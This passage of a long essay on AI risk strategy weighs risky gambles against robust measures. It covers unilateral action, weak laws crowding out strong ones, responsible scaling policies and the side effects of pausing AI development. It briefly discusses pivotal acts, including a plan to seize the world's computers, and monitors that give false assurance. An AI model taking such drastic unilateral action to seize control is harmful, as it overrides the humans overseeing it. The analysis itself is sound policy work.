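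Suppose someone can't tell whether the chance of survival is 5 percent or 80 percent. On a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, these chances correspond to means of about −1.6 and +0.8. The table shows the effect of a gamble that doubles the standard deviation and may also lower the mean. The last column shows how likely the 5 percent case must be for the gamble to be worth taking.

| Choice | Survival if the odds are poor | Survival if the odds are good | Average, if each is equally likely | Needed probability of poor odds |
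|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gamble | 5% | 80% | 42.5% | |
| Gamble that leaves the mean alone | 20.5% | 66.3% | 43.4% | 47% |
| Gamble that lowers the mean by 0.5 | 14.2% | 56.8% | 35.5% | 72% |
| Gamble that lowers the mean by 1 | 9.3% | 46.8% | 28.1% | 89% |

A gamble that doesn't change the mean raises the chance of survival by less than one percentage point for someone who thinks poor and good odds equally likely. If it lowers the mean by 1, only someone nearly certain that the odds are poor should take it. If people could find out the true odds first and gamble only if the odds were poor, the average chance of survival would be 50.3 percent. A long shot is therefore better if it can wait until the odds are known.

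The coach also has good statistics on the gamble, from 2,206 minutes of play in one season. Asness and Brown find that if a team were a quarter less likely to score with its goalie pulled, it should wait until about two and a half minutes remained. An error of that size would be small for AI, because nobody has attempted a pivotal act, and Yudkowsky's warning about plans that seem to have a 40 percent chance implies that people overrate such gambles by far more than a quarter.

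Failures in AI may also vary in severity much more than defeats in hockey. Suppose a score above 0 means success, a score between −4 and 0 means a disaster that humanity survives, and anything below −4 means extinction. With a mean of −2, doubling the standard deviation from 1 to 2 raises the chance of success from 2.3 to 15.9 percent, and the chance of extinction by the same amount. The gamble is then worthwhile only for someone who thinks the difference in value between success and a survivable disaster is greater than the difference between a survivable disaster and extinction. This concern doesn't apply to those who believe that every failure means extinction, unless they think some futures would be worse than extinction.

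The gamble may also cause other harm. One of Ladish's readers pointed out that a drastic action might be worth a lot of pain if it improved humanity's chances by 2 percent, but perhaps not if it improved them by 0.02 percent. Someone who cares only about winning would take the action in either case.

A losing hockey team will lose if nothing changes before the end, but people can be in danger while they are still safe for the moment. A gambler with two dollars must bet on ten fair coin flips and is out once the money is gone. Betting one dollar at a time gives a 45 percent chance of lasting all ten flips, while betting two dollars gives 25 percent. *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (2026) finds the same pattern in a model of repeated bets with a point of no return. Far from that point, people can vary their bets widely and almost always survive,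 but close to it, larger bets sharply reduce survival.

So a pessimist needs to say which kind of trouble humanity is in. If somebody will soon launch a fatal system whatever anyone does, humanity is more like the hockey team, and doing nothing is hopeless. If people can still hold back, they are more like the gambler, and taking a large risk could end a game they would otherwise have stayed in.

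### Many gamblers

A coach also makes the decision alone, whereas many companies and governments could each gamble with AI. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that if several well-meaning people can each take a risky step that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgment, the step will be taken too often. The person who acts is likely to be the one who most underestimates the harm. The paper recommends a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone.

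*Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* replies that this applies only to people who ignore what others' restraint implies. My decision to act matters only if nobody else acts, a rational person would think, and if nobody else acts, perhaps they have all seen a problem. In one of its examples, 15 people each judge correctly 75 percent of the time whether a step is good, and mistakes in either direction are equally bad. If the step is in fact harmful, these are the chances that it happens anyway:

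| How they decide | Chance that the harmful step happens |
|---|---|
| Each follows their own judgment | 99% |
| Each allows for the others' restraint | 43% |
| They take a majority vote | 2% |

Careful reasoning helps a great deal, but voting helps far more, which is a strong reason to take such gambles jointly or not at all.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Many useful things have come from people who ignored the majority. But history can't include a gamble that killed everyone, so it is a poor guide to gambles that could do so.

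Taking many independent gambles helps if one success is enough to solve the problem, but is dangerous if one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. If ten research teams each try a different idea with a 5 percent chance of solving alignment, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one succeeds, and the failures waste only money and time. The chance of a catastrophe is also about 40 percent if ten companies each deploy a system with a 5 percent chance of causing one.

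### Long shots with a limited downside

This suggests combining robust actions with long shots that can't do much harm if they fail. Suppose again that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that the chance of survival is 80 percent if it is easy and 5 percent if it is hard. Spending a whole budget on robust measures would raise these figures to 90 and 8 percent. Spending half would achieve most of that gain, raising them to 88 and 7 percent, because people would fund the best measures first.

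The same budget could instead fund ten independent research ideas, any one of which would ensure survival if it worked. The best five have a 2 percent chance each and the other five have 0.5 percent each. With these invented numbers, the chances of survival are:

| Spending | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on robust measures | 90% | 8% | 49% |
| All on long shots | 82.4% | 16.3% | 49.3% |
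| Half on each | 89.2% | 15.9% | 52.5% |

The mixture has the best average because the second half of either budget adds much less than the first. It also comes within one percentage point of the best result in each case. If robust measures also gained time, the researchers could try more ideas, much as a Magic player who survives another turn draws another card.

*Our work is low skill expression* recommends a similar mixture. It compares AI safety to venture capital, in which most investments fail, a few pay for the rest, and the winners often looked strange at first. It argues that the field should try many approaches, since nobody can reliably tell which is best, and should fund some ideas because most people find them unpromising.

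The advantage disappears if the long shots are even slightly dangerous. If each of the five funded ideas had more than about a 1.4 percent chance of killing everyone, the mixture would do worse on average than robust measures alone. Research on an unusual alignment method could easily stay below that limit if the researchers worked with weak models, but a plan to seize control of the world's computers would almost certainly exceed it.

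## Can partial measures make the outcome worse?

Cautious measures can do harm, even when each would belong in an ideal plan. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster explained why in 1956 with their theory of the second best. They showed that if people can't meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting more of the others may not help and may even leave them worse off.

### Two good reforms that fail separately

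Suppose one company makes all the paint in a region. Buyers value the Qth tin at 100 − Q, and each tin costs 20 to make and does 50 of damage through pollution. The region has two problems. The company has no competitors, so it restricts output to keep prices high, and it pays nothing for its pollution. The table shows the net benefit to the region after subtracting production costs and pollution damage:

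| | No pollution tax | Pollution tax of 50 a tin |
|---|---|---|
| One company | 400 | 337.5 |
| Many competing companies | −800 | 450 |

Introducing competition and the tax together gives the best result, but either one alone is worse than doing nothing. The ideal output is 30 tins. The untaxed monopoly makes 40, which is fairly close, because its high prices happen to limit pollution. Competition without the tax raises output to 80, and the tax without competition cuts it to 15.

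Nobody can assume that a measure will help just because the ideal plan would include it, but this doesn't mean that partial reforms usually fail.

An AI policy can fail in the same way if it reaches only some developers. Suppose a careful company's system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless company's has a 30 percent chance. Whichever company deploys first settles the outcome, and each is equally likely to be first, so the overall risk is 20 percent. Now suppose a rule that only the careful company obeys halves the risk from its system, but slows it so much that the careless company deploys first nine times in ten. The overall risk rises to 27.5 percent. The rule would lower the overall risk only if the careless company's chance of deploying first stayed below 60 percent. A rule that slowed both companies equally and halved the risk from each system would lower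 the overall risk to 10 percent.

Karnofsky's *We're Not Ready* (2023) describes how partial regulation could make the outcome worse. If regulation has so many loopholes that it works as an honour system, the people most worried about the risks may leave AI development altogether while the less worried race ahead.

### When a weak measure displaces a strong one

A weak measure can also do harm if people think it is enough and stop asking for anything stronger. Behavioural scientists tested this in six experiments, mostly on climate policy. They asked participants whether they would introduce a carbon tax. Some participants could also introduce a "nudge", a small change in how a choice is presented. This nudge signed households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. These participants could choose both policies.

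Some of the experiments varied whether the nudge was available at all, and others varied which policy people considered first. Two tested an expansion of social security, with automatic enrolment in a pension plan as the nudge. The table shows support for the stronger policy:

| Stronger policy and participants | Without the nudge, or before it | With the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, 201 people | 70% | 55% |
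| Carbon tax, 800 people, mild description | 72% | 63% |
| Carbon tax, same study, description stressing its costs | 46% | 38% |
| Carbon tax, 802 people, green energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| Carbon tax, same study, unrelated pension nudge | 44% | 44% |
| Carbon tax, 1,208 people in the whole study | 61% | 43% |
| Social security, same study | 59% | 41% |
| Carbon tax, 641 public policy alumni in the whole study | 76% | 59% |
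| Social security, same study | 64% | 54% |

Both drops in the 800-person study and the alumni's drop for social security could be due to chance. But the general pattern is fairly consistent, and it includes people trained in policy, more than half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy. The unrelated pension nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so people weren't simply reluctant to introduce two policies at once.

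Participants often rated the nudge as at least as effective as the tax, although a tax would cut emissions far more. In the last experiment, support for the tax was 70 percent when people considered it first and 60 percent when they considered the nudge first. It rose back to 72 percent when the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve. Support for the nudge hardly changed, so advocates can be honest about the limits of a weak measure without losing support for it.

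These were survey answers about hypothetical policies, so they don't show that any legislature dropped a tax because it had adopted a nudge. The nudge also cost people almost nothing, while many AI safety measures are expensive.

Experiments on voluntary rules are closer to the AI case. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) told voters, activists and government officials about environmental programmes that companies had voluntarily adopted. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. In an earlier version of the article, Malhotra and colleagues reported the effect only when nearly every company did. A safety pledge by the whole AI industry may therefore weaken demand for a law more than a pledge by one company would.

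False assurance can change a developer's behaviour as well as the public's. If a monitor halves the chance of harm on each task, but the company trusts it enough to run three times as many tasks, the expected harm rises by 50%. Similarly, after a campaign nudged residents to use less water, they began using more electricity.

### How much crowding out would cancel the gain?

Suppose a strong AI law would cut the risk of catastrophe by 35 percentage points, about what the AI Futures Project expects from its proposed regime. If the law has a 20 percent chance of passing, it cuts the risk by 7 points in expectation. A weak measure available now would cut the risk by 2 points, but the strong law would replace that measure if the law passed.

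The weak measure is worth adopting if it lowers the strong law's chance of passing by less than about 5 percentage points. If it lowered that chance by 15 points, the expected cut in risk would fall from 7 points to 3.7. A weak measure that cut the risk by 10 points would be worth adopting even if it made the strong law impossible to pass, because pursuing the strong law alone gives an expected cut of only 7 points.

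Crowding out is therefore mainly a reason to worry about measures that achieve very little. It also matters more to people who think a strong law has a realistic chance of passing, since someone who puts that chance at 1 percent loses little by settling for a weak law.

### The dispute over scaling policies

In 2023, people concerned about AI had this argument over responsible scaling policies. In these published policies, AI companies promise to have protections in place before their models reach certain dangerous capabilities, and to pause if they can't.

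*Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* argues that the policies would mislead governments. Nuclear regulators set numerical limits, such as a reactor design standard of one core-damage accident in 10,000 years. Anthropic's policy described one danger as "unlikely", which could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. The critique also objects to a clause that would let a company continue if it feared that less responsible rivals were ahead, which Anthropic adopted only in a weakened form. Every company considers itself responsible, so the full clause could excuse all of them.

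The main political risk the critique raised was that companies would present weak policies as proof that safety needed no sacrifice, and that officials couldn't tell weak policies from strong ones. It suggested renaming the policies "voluntary safety commitments" and opening each with a statement that nobody could show it was sufficient. The carbon tax experiments suggest this is good advice, though they came from another field.

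Defenders agreed that responsible scaling policies were not enough. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* says voluntary adoption is no substitute for regulation, but even early policies could reduce risk by making protective work urgent and a pause more likely. *RSPs are pauses done right*, by an Anthropic employee who had previously worked at MIRI, calls good scaling policies a necessary first step and criticizes campaigners for a pause for having no coherent policy.

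Karnofsky thought that people who disagreed about the size of the risk could still agree on conditions that would justify a pause. He recognised that governments might treat company policies as sufficient, but thought this danger fairly small. He argued that lawmakers would treat the companies' promises as a minimum if there was strong political support for regulation, and that otherwise a promise to pause under some conditions would be better than nothing. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her, and some readers wondered how much this affected his view.

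His argument is weakest when lawmakers are undecided and a reassuring promise might sway them. The experiments with voters, activists and officials suggest this can happen.

A commenter on the critique thought the real disagreement was about time. The commenter believed that writing scaling policies into law would make better laws easier to pass later, because legislators would keep getting new chances to act as AI became more important to the economy. The critique assumed there would be too little time to revise a weak law before the danger became serious.

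### Is transparency first too slow?

The same disagreement returned in early 2026 over legislation. Amodei had argued in an essay that laws on loss of control should start with transparency. Companies would have to disclose information about their safety practices, and lawmakers could use that evidence to write binding rules later. He feared that detailed rules written too early would become "safety theater", and laws are hard to undo.

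In Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* (2026), Shakeel Hashim argues that starting with mild rules and adding stricter ones later doesn't fit Amodei's own forecast that powerful AI was only one or two years away. California passed SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, in September 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, and Hashim sees no reason to expect stricter rules to take less than a year. He also thinks mild proposals make the warnings less believable, since people may conclude that someone who asks for so little can't be very worried.

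Later events count partly against his argument. By November, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had called for pacing, and Amodei had proposed stricter legislation. Passing modest laws evidently hadn't satisfied the lawmakers who wrote them. But neither the call nor the proposal is binding, so the complaint about speed still applies.

Starting with transparency makes the most sense if the first law produces evidence needed to write a second, and if lawmakers can act on that evidence in time. They could speed up the response by including stricter requirements in the first law that take effect if disclosures reveal particular dangers.

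### Pausing too early, or in the wrong places

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Some would damage trust. If a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse to pause again when it would help. If people ignore calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows, they may ignore later warnings too.

The 2023 open letter that called for a pause is a partial test of whether a failed call undermines later ones. Developers kept going and no catastrophe followed, yet in 2026 many AI company employees asked for the means to slow down, and Amodei came out in favour of pacing. The letter doesn't seem to have ruined these later calls, but this is only one case, and nobody knows how much support there would have been without the letter.

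A pause might also move dangerous work to places where people are less careful. Developers could relocate to another country or continue in secret. An exemption for national security could shift work from companies to the military, with less outside scrutiny and more emphasis on weapons. Large-scale cheating is possible even under a treaty. Carlsmith points out that the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for many years under a convention that lacked effective verification.

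Badly drafted rules might also lead companies to spend their effort on paperwork instead of reducing risk, and might slow down useful applications. Amodei has a similar worry about detailed laws. A strict rule can therefore give false assurance as easily as a weak one.

In 2023, Karnofsky compared two imperfect pauses in AI development. He thought a US law against training runs larger than the biggest at the time would probably be good if it had broad public support and was meant to last until scientists could convincingly limit the risk. He thought this held even if the law began with weak enforcement and no limits on chips or algorithms, because it would show other countries how seriously the United States took the danger. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy, chips and algorithms kept improving, and the next president was likely to cancel it. He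 had little confidence in either judgment, but the contrast suggests that public support and how long a pause lasts can matter more than complete coverage at the start.

A campaign to pause AI can have side effects even if it fails. Bostrom fears that it might polarise opinion, radicalise some supporters, or lead AI companies to play down the risks and sideline safety researchers. But he notes that it might also attract money for safety research, which opponents of a pause may accept as an alternative.

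### Progress that builds up during a pause

If a pause stops large training runs while chips and algorithms keep improving, developers may be able to make a very large jump when the pause ends. People in the field call this an overhang. If the compute needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, the estimate Carlsmith uses, a training budget would go about eight times as far after a two-year pause, even without new chips.

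The danger of the pause is that AI capabilities then increase all at once, so developers can't study the models in between and society has no time to get used to them. This is a danger even if the pause doesn't make AI more capable at a given date than it would otherwise have been.

How much this matters depends on whether one large step is more dangerous than several small ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five ordinary steps each carry a hazard of 0.02. Together they give a 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe. If danger is proportional to the size of a step, one jump five times as large carries the same total risk, and any safety research done during the pause is a net gain. If danger grows with the square of the step's size, the jump has a hazard of 0.5, or a 39 percent chance of catastrophe. Research during the pause would then have to remove four-fifths of the hazard to bring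 the risk back down to that of the five ordinary steps. If research reduced the hazard at a rate of 10 percent a year, that would take about 16 years.

Nobody knows which assumption is more accurate. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for historical examples of a hardware overhang and found none. That is some reason to doubt that one would occur with AI, but it isn't strong evidence about such an unusual technology. Any slowdown in algorithmic progress during the pause would make the overhang smaller.

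The best protection is to lift the restrictions gradually. Karnofsky's ideal is a series of small increases in scale, with another pause whenever the next increase would bring more than a negligible risk of catastrophe. Carlsmith also prefers restraint at each new level of capability to a single pause followed by an unrestricted race. Limits on chip production would reduce the overhang too, but one reader of Karnofsky's essay thought a long halt in hardware would destroy so many jobs and so much wealth that the public would turn against it.

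### Concentrated power and lost ground

Carlsmith's main worry about restraint is that enforcing it could put too much power in too few hands. He doesn't think every form of restraint does this. When a company slows down voluntarily, nobody gains new powers. A domestic regulator can also approve or reject AI systems without building any, just as the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft without making them.

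The danger is greater when governments merge AI development into one project, or when one country becomes strong enough to impose limits on the others. Effective monitoring might also require intrusive surveillance, especially if officials looked for secret work on algorithms. Bostrom fears that an apparatus strong enough to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarian rule.

International approval of new systems is particularly hard. A company seeking permission to build a stronger model has to explain why it is safe, which may mean revealing its algorithms. Within one country, neutral officials can read these secrets and keep them from competitors. But the United States would expect an international body that included Chinese staff to leak them. Leaks would help any secret project catch up, so the pause could not last as long. Governments could avoid this by sharing everything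 openly, but the leading country would give up its advantage. If they instead approved nothing, the pause would have no proper way to end. Carlsmith hopes that AI tools for verification might help, but he knows of no complete answer.

Restraint can also cause democratic countries to lose their lead over authoritarian ones. This might happen if only the democracies regulated, or if an agreement gave the others time to catch up. Carlsmith thinks AI safety advocates have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off, though an agreement that kept every country at its current level would avoid it in principle.

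These harms have to be compared with what would happen without restraint. Unrestricted AI development could also concentrate power in one company or government, and a delay might give people time to build better checks. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring openness, and setting expiry dates on emergency powers.

A rival also doesn't always gain by racing. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if your rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Rushing looks better if you expect the rival to rush, but it adds 40 percentage points to the risk if the rival would have held back. A campaign for a pause could therefore do harm if it convinced both governments that AI is a prize to fight over, while a believable offer of mutual restraint could do a lot of good.

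### A pause that never ends

A pause might also last too long. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that any pause has a considerable chance of becoming an indefinite ban in practice. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Repeated delay could happen even if nobody's preferences were inconsistent. If the people in charge are usually neither old nor ill, each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades, while others die without medicine that superintelligence might have provided.

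He expects competition to prevent endless delay unless a single dominant developer or an international body controls the timing. A permanent pause and a widely evaded one are therefore nearly opposite dangers, since an agreement might hold AI back forever if nobody can evade it but is unlikely to if many developers do.

People also disagree about how bad a permanent ban would be. Someone who expects present methods to kill everyone may accept a ban as the lesser evil. Carlsmith thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but he also thinks restraint will in practice be too imperfect to prevent it permanently.

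### Which measures carry which dangers?

The table gives a rough rating of each danger for four kinds of partial action, based on the arguments above:

| Danger | A developer uses up its lead | One country's moratorium | Worldwide ban | Voluntary policy or transparency law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People think it is enough | Moderate | Moderate | Low | High |
| Less careful developers get ahead | Low while the lead lasts | High | Low if enforcement is tight | Low |
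| Progress builds up and comes out at once | Low | Moderate | High if chips and algorithms keep improving | Low |
| Power becomes concentrated | Low, unless gaining the lead required it | Moderate, higher with a military exemption | High | Low |
| It never ends | Low | Moderate | High | Low |

Bostrom finds using up a lead relatively attractive because it is less likely to cause many of these harms, though a short lead may leave a developer too little time to achieve much. He also describes a more limited international agreement, in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. This agreement would be less likely to become permanent than a full ban and would include the two most important competitors, but it would still depend on detecting secret work.

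### Checks before adopting a partial measure

- **Whom does it slow?** A measure is more likely to help if it covers the least careful developers who could build the dangerous system. In the example of the two companies, a rule that only the careful one obeyed raised the overall risk.
- **Would it be worth having if nothing stronger followed?** If so, crowding out matters much less. If it achieves very little, even a small loss of support for a stronger measure could cancel the gain.
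- **Do its supporters say how much danger remains?** In the carbon tax experiment, telling people how little the nudge achieved restored support for the tax at almost no cost to the nudge.
- **Is there time for the next step?** A transparency law is a poor first move if it takes three years to pass and the danger may arrive in two. It is better if stricter duties take effect automatically.
- **What keeps improving while it is in force, and how does it end?** A halt in training followed by an unrestricted race risks a sudden jump. Small steps with a safety review before each one reduce that risk.
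- **Who gains power, and who can take it away?** A regulator that reviews AI systems is less dangerous than one that also builds them. Independent oversight and expiry dates also help, provided that the rules don't lapse whenever a new government takes office.
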